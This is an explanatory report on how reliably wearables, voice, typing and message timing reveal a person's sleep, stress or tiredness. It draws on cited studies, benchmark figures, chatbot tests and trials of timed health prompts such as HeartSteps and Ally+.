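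A hypothetical watch correctly labels 95 per cent of the minutes its wearer sleeps but only half of the minutes the wearer lies awake. On a good night, the wearer spends eight hours in bed and sleeps for seven. The watch counts 399 of the 420 sleeping minutes as sleep, along with 30 of the 60 waking minutes. Its total of 429 minutes is only 9 too high, because the errors nearly cancel out. On a bad night, the wearer sleeps for only five of the eight hours, or 300 minutes. The watch counts 285 of those minutes as sleep, along with 90 of the 180 waking minutes, so its total of 375 is 75 minutes too high.

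A watch like this is least accurate for people who lie awake, who may also be the ones who most need help with sleep. It is more accurate for the user who had the job offer, because a late bedtime and an early start were the main reasons that night was short. A chatbot is therefore more likely to be right when it says "you were in bed for only four hours" than when it says "you slept well" to someone who spent eight hours in bed.

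Sleep stages are harder to get right. In the example reply from Google's framework, the user's deep-sleep share of 12.7 per cent is low compared with a recommended 20 to 25 per cent. For someone who sleeps seven hours, 12.7 per cent is 53 minutes and 20 per cent is 84, so the shortfall would disappear if the tracker had mistaken 31 minutes of deep sleep for light sleep. The reply also describes the low deep sleep and the low readiness score as probably related, but they would almost certainly be related if the same night's recording contributed to both.

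One defence is to wait for more nights of data. Tan and colleagues used at least 14 nights for each person so that their system could compare one week with the next. They also wrote a rule against applying the seven-hour guideline for adults under 65 to a single short night. A system that followed this rule could report that the user slept four hours but could not conclude that they had a sleep problem.

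### How well stress scores match felt stress

Sleep estimates can be checked against a laboratory recording, but stress has no such standard. Researchers usually compare a device's stress estimates with what people report. Bodily and felt stress correspond only weakly, so a mismatch could mean that the device is wrong or that the person hasn't noticed their own strain.

*Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* followed first-year medical and biomedical students through a week that ended in an important exam and a week without one. The researchers trained a separate model for each student to tell the weeks apart from bodily signals, mood reports or both. This design gives each week an objective label and tests whether wristband data adds anything to mood reports. But exam weeks also involve late nights and long hours sitting down, so a model could distinguish the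 weeks without detecting stress.

Studies that rely on reports get moderate results. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation*, a review, lists two examples. In a study of 140 healthy women, a model used wristband readings and smoking status to identify chronic stress from social tension with 79 per cent accuracy. In a study of 168 office workers, a model was 69.1 per cent accurate at telling whether a worker's stress score had gone up or down. Guessing would get about half right if rises and falls were equally common. The model in the second study used skin conductance, which many consumer watches don't measure.

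A detector often does worse on people whose data it wasn't trained on. Researchers test for this by training a model on data from everyone except one person, then testing it on that person's data. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) found that differences between people's bodies significantly reduced performance in this test, and recommends adapting models to the individual. Shimgekar and colleagues cite research in which wearable data tracked people's reported stress from day to day, but they describe detection in ordinary life as difficult, largely because people differ.

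Emotion detectors can also become less reliable when they move from the laboratory to ordinary life. *FEEL* (2026) tested detectors on data from settings other than those they were trained in. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most real cases and raises few false alarms. Laboratory-trained models reached 0.76 at best and were inconsistent. Detectors trained on structured tasks with moderate variety did better, scoring up to 0.88 on real-life data for telling pleasant from unpleasant feelings. These are the best results among many combinations of models and signals, so a typical detector would do worse. Still, they suggest that more varied training data can solve part of the problem.

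### Can a language model tell how someone feels?

The BALMS study gave language models one or two weeks of a person's sensor data and asked them to predict how the person had rated their own mood, stress or anxiety. Four of the five models were small open ones, and the fifth was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The study tested each model with four ways of supplying the data, including PHIA's, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step, for a total of 40 combinations for each kind of rating.

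The baseline was a program that ignored the sensors and always predicted the average rating from the training data. The figures below show the average gap between the predictions and people's own ratings, on each questionnaire's scale.

| Rating | Source of the data | Error of the constant guess | Lowest error of any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Phone sensors | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Stress | Fitbit, 16 people | 0.48 | 0.45 |
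| Anxiety | Phone sensors and Fitbit | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Only 12 of the 120 combinations beat the constant guess. Nine of those predicted mood, using data from phones rather than wearables. For stress, the best combination improved on the guess by 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and some of that may be luck, since it was the best of 40. Predictions got worse when the researchers put more days of figures directly into the model's input, but systems that picked out similar past days did better with a longer history.

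Larger models would probably do better, since the stronger models in the test generally had lower errors. The average error also doesn't reliably show whether a system could pick out someone's bad days. The constant guess can't, because it gives the same answer every day. A model that always rated stress a full point too high would have a larger error than the constant guess, but it would put the days in the right order.

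The models also had to explain their predictions, and a second language model graded the explanations. It found that many from the open models were well written but rarely compared one period properly with another. A user couldn't have told from the quality of the writing whether the model had found a real pattern.

### One man's heart, graded from F to B

In January 2026, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he asked for a simple score for his heart health and longevity, ChatGPT gave him an F. His doctor disagreed, saying his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. Fowler's column also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026).

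After Fowler connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D. When he asked the same question repeatedly, the grades ranged from F to B. ChatGPT sometimes forgot his age and sex, and sometimes left out blood tests it had access to. Claude first gave him a C, then grades between C and B−.

ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. A proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask. Apple says it has validated its estimates, but independent researchers found that they can be too low by an average of 13 per cent. Fowler also noticed that his resting heart rate readings shifted whenever he got a new watch. ChatGPT treated those shifts as changes in his heart, so a comparison with his personal baseline would have been wrong even with correct arithmetic.

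OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the wide swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. It said it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' answers naturally vary. Fowler was testing an early version, and one man's experience can't show how common the problem was. But asking the same question twice is a useful test even when no one knows the right answer, because the F and the B that Fowler's heart received can't both be correct.

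He had more success with narrower requests that ChatGPT could answer from the record, such as charts and a question about how his activity had changed after he had children. To grade his heart, ChatGPT had to choose which measurements to use and how much weight to give each, and it seems to have chosen differently each time. Asking whether a user is stressed is closer to asking for that grade than to asking about step counts.

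### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a stress detector has 80 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it raises an alert in 80 per cent of stressful moments. It also has 80 per cent specificity, so it stays silent in 80 per cent of the others. If the user is stressed 10 per cent of the time, 1,000 checks would give these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
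| Not stressed | 180 | 720 | 900 |

The detector raises 260 alerts, of which 80, or about 31 per cent, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because calm moments are nine times as common as the moments it is meant to detect. Overall, the detector is right in 80 per cent of checks, but a useless detector that never raised an alert would be right in 90 per cent.

The same detector looks much better in a laboratory where half the recordings come from stressful tasks, because 80 per cent of its alerts there would be right. A wearable that produced a new stress value every three minutes, as in the Garmin study, would make 480 checks a day. At the rates in the table, the wearer would get about 125 alerts, of which some 86 would be false. Neighbouring readings tend to agree, so many alerts would arrive in clusters, and a sensible designer would require several high readings in a row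 before sending one. Shimgekar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers tested a combination of wearable stress alerts and a chatbot on themselves, and found that only a fraction of the alerts called for any intervention.

Even so, an alert in this example raises the chance that the user is stressed from 10 per cent to 31 per cent, which could help a seller choose when to send an offer. An assistant designed to help the user can ask about the reading, in case this is one of the 69 per cent of alerts when the user isn't stressed. Shimgekar and colleagues recommend that chatbots present readings as questions. If the assistant says "Your pulse was higher than usual last night. Any idea why?", the user can answer that they had a fever or three glasses of wine, but a seller who wanted to keep the timing of an offer secret couldn't ask.

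## Inferring tiredness and arousal from voice, wording and typing

Suppose the user with the job offer owns no ring or watch. At nine in the evening they talk to ChatGPT about the letter, sounding a little hoarse, and mention that they didn't get to bed until two. Software could estimate how tired they are from the sound of their voice or from what they say. If they typed instead, it could use their wording, the hour and perhaps the rhythm of their keystrokes. What the user says about their sleep is often the most useful signal.

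### From sound to prediction

The older way to analyse a voice starts by cutting the recording into short pieces and calculating features, which are numbers that describe the sound. Pitch is the number of times a second that the vocal folds open and close, loudness is calculated from the size of the changes in air pressure, and speech rate is the number of syllables a second. Other features describe pauses and how creaky or breathy the voice is. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, 2024) compared its own method with a standard set of 4,368 features.

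A classifier then combines the features into a prediction. A simple one multiplies each feature by a weight learned from labelled recordings and adds up the results. Suppose the user's pitch varies less than average by one standard deviation, and their pauses are longer than average by 1.5. With invented weights of −0.8 for pitch variation and 0.6 for pauses, and a constant of −1.2, the score is:

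(−0.8 × −1) + (0.6 × 1.5) − 1.2 = 0.5

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), converts the score into a probability of 0.62 that the user is tired. Anyone can see from the weights that the pauses contributed slightly more than the pitch. But the result would be the same if the user were wide awake and paused because the decision was difficult.

Newer models take in audio more directly. A neural network called an encoder converts the sound into long lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with any text. The encoder learns in training which properties of the sound help it produce the right output, rather than being programmed to measure specific ones such as pitch or pauses. That training often rewards getting the words right. For example, both models tested in *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's system for transcribing speech.

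ChatGPT has changed in the same direction. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the original ChatGPT Voice transcribed the user's speech before a language model wrote the answer. Advanced Voice Mode used a single model that took in and produced audio, but it had to wait for the user to stop speaking. GPT-Live, launched in July 2026, listens and responds continuously.

### Can software hear a short night?

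In 2019, research teams competed to predict sleepiness from speech in a challenge at Interspeech, a speech-technology conference. *Deep Neural Baselines for Computational Paralinguistics* (2019) describes the data as 16,462 clips, each about four seconds long, from 915 people who spoke between 6 p.m. and midnight. The speakers and outside observers rated sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, from 1 for extremely alert to 9 for very sleepy, and the average rating became the label for each recording. In an earlier challenge, in 2011, teams only had to classify a voice as sleepy or not, according to *A Novel Fusion of Attention and Sequence to Sequence Autoencoders* (2020).

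In their review of these contests, Thoret and colleagues report that the best systems could separate sleepy from non-sleepy voices with over 80 per cent accuracy, but that people's sleepiness ratings were hard to predict. The labels may be part of the problem, because they include observers' impressions, so a system can score well by learning who seems sleepy to other people. A classifier can also score well by recognising individual speakers, for example if one man was sleepy in every recording of him. This is harder with more speakers. *Speech Tasks Relevant to Sleepiness Determined with Deep Transfer Learning* (2021) used recordings from 6,650 people, but the labels were still people's own ratings.

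Thoret and colleagues instead controlled how much people slept. They recorded 22 healthy women aged 30 to 50 reading aloud from *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Each woman read in three sessions on the day after a normal night in the laboratory, and in three more after two nights of at most three hours' sleep each. The researchers cut the recordings into 15-second pieces and trained a classifier to tell which pieces were recorded after the short nights, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

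| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One classifier for everyone, tested on new pieces from the same women | 77% |
| One classifier for everyone, tested on a woman it had not been trained on | 56% |
| A separate classifier for each woman | 86% |

A chatbot hearing a user for the first time faces the task in the second row, where the classifier was barely better than guessing. One reason is that lost sleep didn't change every voice in the same way. Some women spoke more flatly after the short nights, as earlier researchers had expected, but others became more animated. The sound of their vowels also changed. Thoret and colleagues suggest this could come from an inflamed throat or nose, though they didn't measure inflammation.

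Even the 86 per cent may be too optimistic. All of a woman's rested recordings came from one day and all her sleep-deprived recordings from another, so a slight cold on one of those days could have helped the classifier tell them apart. The researchers kept the room and microphone the same, and showed that the classifiers separated sessions from different days better than sessions from the same day. But anything else that changed between the two days, not just lost sleep, could also explain that result. It would be better to train the classifier on one run of short nights and test it on the next.

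*Predicting subjective sleepiness during auditory cognitive testing using voice signaling analysis* (Te, Boland and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler signal, the delay before someone starts to speak. In the study, 16 adults over 55 with a history of insomnia and of taking sleeping pills took a word-memory test on their phones and rated how sleepy they had felt. Across 1,513 recordings, longer delays were associated with greater sleepiness. When tested on people outside its training data, a model predicted the ratings with an average F1 score of 0.80. But the model also used data on their mood, caffeine intake, age and medication, so the delay alone would probably predict sleepiness less accurately. In a memory test, a long delay may also mean that the person is trying to remember the word.

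Estimating how long someone has been awake is harder still. *Predicting Fatigue and Psychophysiological Test Performance from Speech for Safety-Critical Environments* reports on aviation professionals who read aloud during a sleep-deprivation experiment. Voice models estimated their time awake with an average error of about ten hours. By nine in the evening, the job-offer user has been awake for nearly fifteen hours. An estimate that was off by ten hours could suggest that they got up that afternoon or that they hadn't been to bed the night before.

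The time of day also affects the voice. The review *Voice Stress Analysis* describes a simulated bombing mission in which 12 aircrew went short of sleep. Their pitch and word duration fell in the early hours of the morning, when they also did worst on mental tests. A chatbot comparing a person's voice at 4 a.m. and at noon might therefore find a difference even if the person had slept well.

### What language models pick up from tone

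Researchers have tested speech-capable language models mainly on emotions, including high-arousal ones such as anger. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used recordings in which speakers said neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotional tones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right emotion from the audio 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. When the recordings contained only sounds such as laughs and sighs, its accuracy was 15.7 per cent, lower than the 32.6 per cent it would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion.

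When a speaker's words and tone conflict, models tend to rely on the words. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models did this even when researchers told them to rely on the voice.

Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used a speech synthesiser to make four versions of each of 353 questions and instructions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. They then asked eight models to ignore the content and label the voice. When only the voice was frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1 per cent of the clips as frustrated. Yet the models reported frustration in 40 to 75 per cent of clips with frustrated wording.

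To check whether the models failed because the synthetic voices didn't sound frustrated enough, Luo and colleagues asked ten people to judge excerpts from 50 of the items. The listeners were right 65.3 per cent of the time, which suggests the tone was subtle but audible, while all eight models did no better than chance on the same excerpts. Most of the models could detect a stronger tone, with seven of the eight recognising anger performed by actors in at least 72 per cent of clips.

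The researchers trained a simple classifier on the audio encoder output of the two models whose internal workings they could examine. Given the neutral and frustrated recordings of the same item, it picked out the frustrated one 67 per cent of the time for one model and 69 per cent for the other. At the point where the models produce an answer, the figures had dropped to 61 and 54 per cent. Some information about tone enters these models, but much of it is no longer easy to find by the time they reply. Further training might preserve more of it, so later models could be much better at detecting tone.

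A model's behaviour can also change with the user's tone when the model doesn't identify that tone. The accuracy of one of the eight models, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, on neutrally worded tasks was 7.7 percentage points higher when the voice was frustrated, though the model almost never labelled that voice as frustrated. Asking a model about a user's state is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether that state affects its replies.

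Results also depend on the instructions researchers give the model. Zhang and colleagues tested two open models on 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. Changing the instructions shifted one model's score on a single collection by as much as 49 points out of 100. Even with the best instruction for each collection, both models did worse than purpose-built classifiers on all 30 collections where a comparison was possible.

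People remain far ahead on broader tests. *EmoS* (2026) tests whether models can perceive, understand, use and manage emotion in speech. People averaged 84.8 per cent, compared with 54.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio and 26.4 for random guessing. GPT-4o-Audio is old by the standards of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

### What the user writes, and at what hour

A written remark such as "I was up until two" needs almost no inference, and the user may add a cause that a smart ring can't detect, such as a crying baby. But people can exaggerate or joke, and most will not mention their sleep when they ask for help with a letter.

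Wording is less reliable. Chen and colleagues also gave models transcripts of speech in which the words and tone expressed the same emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right emotion 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for always choosing the most common one. This was a test of emotion, and tiredness may leave even fewer signs in the wording. A short message could come from someone who is tired, busy or no longer bothers with pleasantries when writing to a chatbot.

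Luo and colleagues' models had an easier task because a language model rewrote the questions to sound impatient, as if the user doubted that the assistant would answer carefully. Real users are often less explicit. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which keyword rules detected only a small fraction of users' frustration.

The time of a message can be more informative than its style. Suppose the job-offer user sends ChatGPT a message at 1:50 a.m. and another at 6:20. The user can't have slept more than four and a half hours in between, unless someone else was using the account. This estimate is close to the ring's figure of four hours and ten minutes, and it requires no health permission or voice analysis. But it is only an upper limit, and it would mislead on a day when the user had slept until 1:30 a.m. before a night shift. Over several months, though, message times could show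 someone's usual hours and when that person departs from them.

| Signal | Does a chat service receive it? |
|---|---|
| "I was up until two" | Yes, as part of the message |
| Wording and uncorrected typing errors | Yes, as part of the message |
| Time of sending | Yes, but the model receives it only if the software adds it to the input |
| Key timing, pauses and deleted text | Only if the app or web page records them |
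| Sound of the voice | Yes in a voice chat with online processing, but the model that writes the reply may get only a transcript |

### How the user types

Keystroke analysis uses the timing of typing rather than its content, a difference that also matters in European law. If someone presses a key at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 90 and presses the next at 210, the hold time is 90 milliseconds and the gap before the next key is 120. In *Detection of Mental Fatigue in the General Population* (2022), Acien, Morales and colleagues calculated four such measures for up to 150 keystrokes at a time and discarded the record of which keys people had pressed.

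Researchers took a neural network trained to identify people by their typing, using data from a collection of 168,000 typists, and adapted it to detect fatigue with labelled data from just 14 people. Each person typed in two sessions when rested and two after being woken from deep sleep. Results for different versions of the test ranged from 72.2 to 80 per cent on a measure called area under the curve. At 80 per cent, a randomly chosen fatigued sample gets a higher fatigue score than a randomly chosen rested one four times out of five. Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues had reported over 90 per cent on the same measure in *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard* (2015), also with 14 people woken at night.

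These figures are promising, but someone just woken from deep sleep is an extreme case. A person tired after a day's work may type much more like they usually do. Several members of Acien's team also worked for nQ Medical, a company that develops typing analysis for health monitoring.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, analysed 45,042 ordinary typing sessions from the iPhones of 366 first-year doctors, and used the doctors' wearables to find out when they had last woken. The doctors typed fastest about 7.5 hours after waking, when their speed was 0.1 standard deviations above their own average. By about 15.3 hours after waking, it had fallen to just over 0.1 standard deviations below that average. The job-offer user, who got up at 6:10 am, would reach that point just before 9:30 pm.

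The total change is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between one session and another. If typing speeds follow a bell curve, the chance that a random session from the slow hour is slower than one from the fast hour is:

Φ(0.2 / √2) ≈ 0.56

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Guessing would be right half the time, so a chatbot can infer very little from a single typing session about how long the user has been awake. Fang and colleagues also found no significant link between typing speed and how long the doctors had slept the night before, after adjusting for time awake and other factors, so typing speed would be a poor way to detect that a user had slept too little.

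The doctors' data came through SensorKit, an Apple system that lets researchers collect phone measurements from people who agree to it. The system didn't record what the doctors typed or which app they were using. In a chatbot's own text box, autocorrect, dictation and pasted text would interfere with such measurements, and a long pause might only mean that the user had stepped away.

### Does an expression show what someone feels?

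In a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues set out the main scientific objection to emotion recognition. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they often don't, and they also scowl when concentrating. How people express emotion also varies by situation and culture. The review was about faces, but the same objection applies to voices, since a raised voice may come from anger, excitement or a bad phone line.

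A related problem is that a system can match the labels in its training and test data perfectly without measuring what the speaker felt. Of the 35 collections that Zhang and colleagues assembled, 28 are acted, and most of those are labelled with the emotion the actor was supposed to express. The others are usually labelled with what listeners thought they heard. If two of five listeners hear anger, two hear sadness and one hears nothing in particular, there may be no single right answer.

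A chatbot may not need a universal sign of tiredness if it can learn how one person sounds when tired. Thoret and colleagues' experiment supports this with its separate classifiers for each woman, though each woman contributed only one pair of days. The method works even if tiredness makes one person's voice flat and another's animated, as long as each person changes in the same way every time.

A system that infers tiredness from voice would need labelled examples, and connected health data could supply the labels. With a ring's sleep record and a few months of voice chats, developers could train a classifier to distinguish how a user sounds after four hours of sleep from how they sound after eight. If the developers kept the classifier, it could still estimate the user's sleep from their voice after the user disconnected the ring.

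Barrett's objection also matters less for a seller than for a therapist, who needs to be right about whether a client is sad. A seller only needs to know that a particular customer tends to accept offers when the customer sounds a certain way, and software can learn that from past sales without naming an emotion.

### Language, accent, age and illness

Most of these results come from narrow groups. Thoret and colleagues recorded women reading a French novel, Te and colleagues studied older people with insomnia, and Fang and colleagues studied doctors with an average age of 27.7. A rule learned from one group may fail in another. For example, Te and colleagues' speech-delay measure could make a healthy user who is always slow to answer seem sleepy, unless the system compared them with their own usual delay.

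The speaker's language matters because models have much more training data for some languages than for others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one model labelled emotions better on six of the seven collections of non-acted speech when it was asked to transcribe the speech first. The exception was the Urdu collection, which they attribute to current models' limited coverage of languages like Urdu.

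Accents also cause errors at an earlier stage, when software transcribes the speech. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) reports that accents, emotional speech and background noise expose transcription failures that standard tests with clean recordings miss. If the software transcribes "I haven't slept" as "I have slept", a model that relies on the transcript will wrongly infer that the user is rested.

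Illness can change the same signals as fatigue. *The Role of Remote Monitoring in Evaluating Fatigue in Multiple Sclerosis* describes research in which typing patterns differed between people with the disease and healthy people, and were related to the degree of disability but not to scores on a standard fatigue questionnaire. A detector trained on healthy typists could therefore misclassify a permanent disability as tiredness. Comparing each person's typing with their own baseline would help if the condition is stable, but less if it is getting worse.

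### What the companies say they infer

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a safety document for its current voice models, says that they can follow pauses, interruptions and changes in pace. It describes these cues only as a way for the models to decide whether to speak or keep listening. Sleepiness researchers also use pauses and pace, among other features, but the card does not claim that the models infer emotion or tiredness, and it reports no test of whether they can.

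The GPT-Live card does list related risks. OpenAI had testers try to make the models identify sensitive traits from a voice, and also tested for emotional reliance, scams and manipulation. The company has tested voice inferences since at least GPT-4o, an earlier model. The *GPT-4o System Card* lists "ungrounded inferences" among the problems testers looked for. The GPT-Live card says that later rounds of testing confirmed that OpenAI's safeguards worked, but gives no separate results for sensitive traits.

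OpenAI says more about emotion when it addresses developers. Its *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* says that GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model that other companies can build into their products, is better at adjusting its tone, for example by speaking "empathetically when a user is frustrated". The model could do this without detecting frustration in the voice, because a customer's words can make it clear, as in "this is the third time I've called".

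Hume AI, a US company, sells emotion measurement. Its *Expression Measurement API* describes software that scores speech against 415 names for expressions and 190 for voice qualities, and returns those whose scores pass a cutoff. Each score is a probability. The software can analyse recordings or live audio, and the company suggests using it to route or monitor calls.

Hume AI markets voice analysis that scores tiredness among other states. An illustrative example on its website scores the sentence "I've been on hold for twenty minutes" at 0.68 for frustration and 0.34 for tiredness. The company says live scores can inform an agent's responses. A business could therefore add voice analysis to a chatbot whose language model makes little use of tone.

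Hume AI says it defines its categories and labels its voice data according to the emotional meanings that people perceive in expressions. A "Tiredness" score of 0.34 would therefore be an estimate of how tired the speaker sounds to listeners, not of how little they slept. The company also acknowledges cultural differences, citing a five-country study in which short vocal sounds conveyed some meanings shared across cultures and others specific to one.

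Hume AI's researchers also wrote *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, which found that some voice agents with access to audio still relied largely on the transcript. The company has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells software for measuring what those agents miss, but Luo and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion.

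## How a system chooses the moment to send a message

An assistant that knows the user with the job offer is tired still has to choose between writing to them this evening, waiting until morning and leaving them alone. Health researchers were working on this kind of choice well before chatbots could read a sleep record, mostly in apps that encourage exercise or help people cope with stress. They use the term just-in-time adaptive intervention, or JITAI, for a programme that decides automatically, from current data about a person, whether, when and how to prompt them.

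### The parts of a timed programme

In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, Nahum-Shani, Smith and colleagues (2017) break a programme that chooses when to send messages into parts. HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk, illustrates them. Decision points are the times when the programme chooses whether to act. HeartSteps has up to five a day, at times the user picks. Tailoring variables are the facts about the person used to make that choice, such as whether their activity tracker shows them already walking. The intervention options are a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to break up a period of sitting, or no message. A decision rule uses the variables to select an option. For example, if the person is already walking, the app sends nothing.

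The programme also needs a near-term result to aim for, which the framework calls a proximal outcome. For HeartSteps, this is the number of steps the user takes in the half-hour after each decision point. The long-term aim is a more active life, but finding out whether a single message contributed to that would take far too long.

*Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* distinguishes moments of vulnerability, when a person is at risk of a bad outcome, from moments of opportunity, when they are open to a good change. Receptivity is the person's readiness to notice a message and use it. Someone trying to give up gambling might be most vulnerable on the evening of payday, but they can't safely read a message then if they are driving home.

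### Comparing what each option would achieve

A programmer can write the decision rule by hand, for example to suggest a walk whenever someone has sat still for an hour. A more general rule estimates what would happen with and without a message, and sends one only if the difference is worth the cost:

expected result with a message − expected result without it > cost of the message

The drawbacks of a prompt can include annoyance and the risk that the user switches off notifications. Suppose a person who walks 600 steps in a lunchtime half-hour would walk 620 after a prompt. At three in the afternoon, the same person would walk 100 steps without a prompt and 180 with one. If the drawbacks are equivalent to losing 40 steps, the app should send the prompt at three, when it adds 80 steps, and not at lunchtime, when it adds 20. An app that compared only the steps taken after a prompt would choose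 lunchtime, because 620 is more than 180.

Software can learn these estimates from people's responses. One common method is the contextual bandit, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to spend some money to find out which one pays best, and wants to spend the rest on that machine. In the contextual version, the payouts also depend on the situation, such as the time of day or how the user slept.

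At each decision point, the software reads the tailoring variables, compares its estimates for the options and usually picks the best. Now and then it tries another option, because otherwise it might never discover that an estimate was too low. It then records the result and adjusts the estimate for that option in that situation. The simplest adjustment is a running average:

new estimate = old estimate + (result − old estimate) / number of tries

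If the user walked an average of 180 steps after each of the first nine afternoon prompts and walks 280 after the tenth, the estimate rises to 180 + (280 − 180)/10 = 190. Practical systems usually replace the separate averages with a formula that pools data from similar situations.

A basic bandit's choice is based only on the immediate result of each prompt. If every prompt makes the user a little less likely to read the next one, the calculation leaves out that effect unless the designers add a penalty for it.

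### A coin toss at every decision point

If an app prompts someone at three every day, researchers can't tell whether the prompt made them walk, because they may walk at three anyway. In a micro-randomised trial, the app instead decides at random, at every decision point, whether to send a message. *MRT for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian et al., 2021) explains the design using HeartSteps as its running example. The first HeartSteps trial lasted six weeks and had 44 participants, each of whom could be randomised up to 210 times.

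The effect of a message is the average number of steps people take after the app sends one, minus the average when it sends nothing. Researchers can calculate this separately for weekdays and weekends, or for days after short and long sleep, to learn which facts belong in the decision rule. According to *Microrandomized trials*, the design also lets them estimate how an effect changes over time.

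In HeartSteps, sending a suggestion of either kind increased steps over the next half-hour by 14 per cent, or 35 steps on an average of 253. This narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, or 24 per cent. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect on steps, although people could follow that advice by standing up and stretching, which adds few steps.

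The effect of the walking suggestions also declined over the weeks. At the start of the study they added 271 steps, more than doubling the average. The overall figure of 59 steps, roughly half a minute's walking, includes both this large early effect and a much smaller later one. Some people hardly took part. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis of data from 37 participants, had to leave out ten who had never interacted with the app.

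Because of this decline, a system that learns from responses, such as a bandit, would overestimate the effect of its messages in the sixth week if it had learned mostly from the first. It might then keep sending them after people had stopped paying attention. A trial of a few days could also make a timing method look far more effective than it would be over a year.

### Will the user answer?

The chatbot coach Ally tries to persuade people to walk more. In an earlier trial in Switzerland, its makers had studied the circumstances in which people replied quickly. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2020) then tested whether software could use those patterns to choose better moments to send messages. The researchers gave 83 iPhone users a new version, Ally+, for three weeks.

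For each message, the app randomly chose one of three timing methods. The first sent the message at a random time. The second used a fixed model, trained on 141 people from the earlier study, to predict whether the user would reply within ten minutes. It checked every five minutes for up to half an hour and sent the message when the model predicted a reply. The third averaged two predicted probabilities, one based on the earlier participants and one learned from the user's own replies, and sent the message if the average was above 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.20 and 0.90 average 0.55, so the app would send the message.

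The models used the time of day, the type of day, the phone's battery, lock and Wi-Fi status, and whether the user was still, moving or in a vehicle. They had no heart rate or sleep data.

| Timing method | Messages | Replies within ten minutes | Difference from random (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,091 | 28.4% | |
| Fixed model | 691 | 39.2% | +10.8 points (5.7 to 16.4) |
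| Model that learned from the user | 241 | 32.8% | +4.4 points (−3.4 to 12.2) |

The fixed model did clearly better than random timing. The learning model's improvement was not statistically significant, but its test was limited. It could start only after a week of data collection, and a software fault then kept it off until partway through the study, so only 61 people received a message from it.

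The 10.8 points may overstate the fixed model's advantage over random timing. If a model found no good moment within half an hour, the app sent the message anyway and counted it as randomly timed. Mishra and colleagues argue that a moment half an hour after a random time is also random. But the model had just rejected those moments. If it could predict replies at all, people would have been less likely than usual to reply then, which would have made random timing look worse than it was.

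The study measured replies to a greeting such as "Good morning", which users had to answer before the coach said anything about walking. A quick reply shows someone is available to talk, but they may still ignore the advice that follows. The participants didn't know the study was about their replies, and the researchers paid them for keeping the app installed, not for answering, so the replies were at least fairly natural.

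Quick replies to randomly timed messages became significantly less common over the three weeks. With the fixed model, the decline was slight and not statistically significant. With the model that learned, quick replies became more common by nearly one percentage point a day, but this trend could have been due to chance. Better timing may therefore slow the loss of interest seen in HeartSteps, but a three-week study is too short to show how long the effect would last.

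Mishra and colleagues describe an earlier stress-management app, built by other researchers, that used a model to time some of its notifications. People responded no differently to those than to the others. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the model used unhelpful information, such as whether people were at home or at work, and had too little data about each person. They also mention a 30-person study in which happy and energetic participants were more available for interruptions than stressed ones. A system that waited for signs of stress might therefore send messages when people are less likely to answer.

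### Timing by signs of stress or difficulty

Most health programmes of this kind make little use of body signals. Of the 62 reviewed in *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, 55 per cent relied entirely on users' own reports, and only 13 relied entirely on automatic monitoring. In 71 per cent, the main aim was to find out whether the programme was practical or acceptable to users, so there is much less evidence on whether timing improves health. *A systematic review of just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) to promote physical activity* called for studies comparing just-in-time support with support without that timing.

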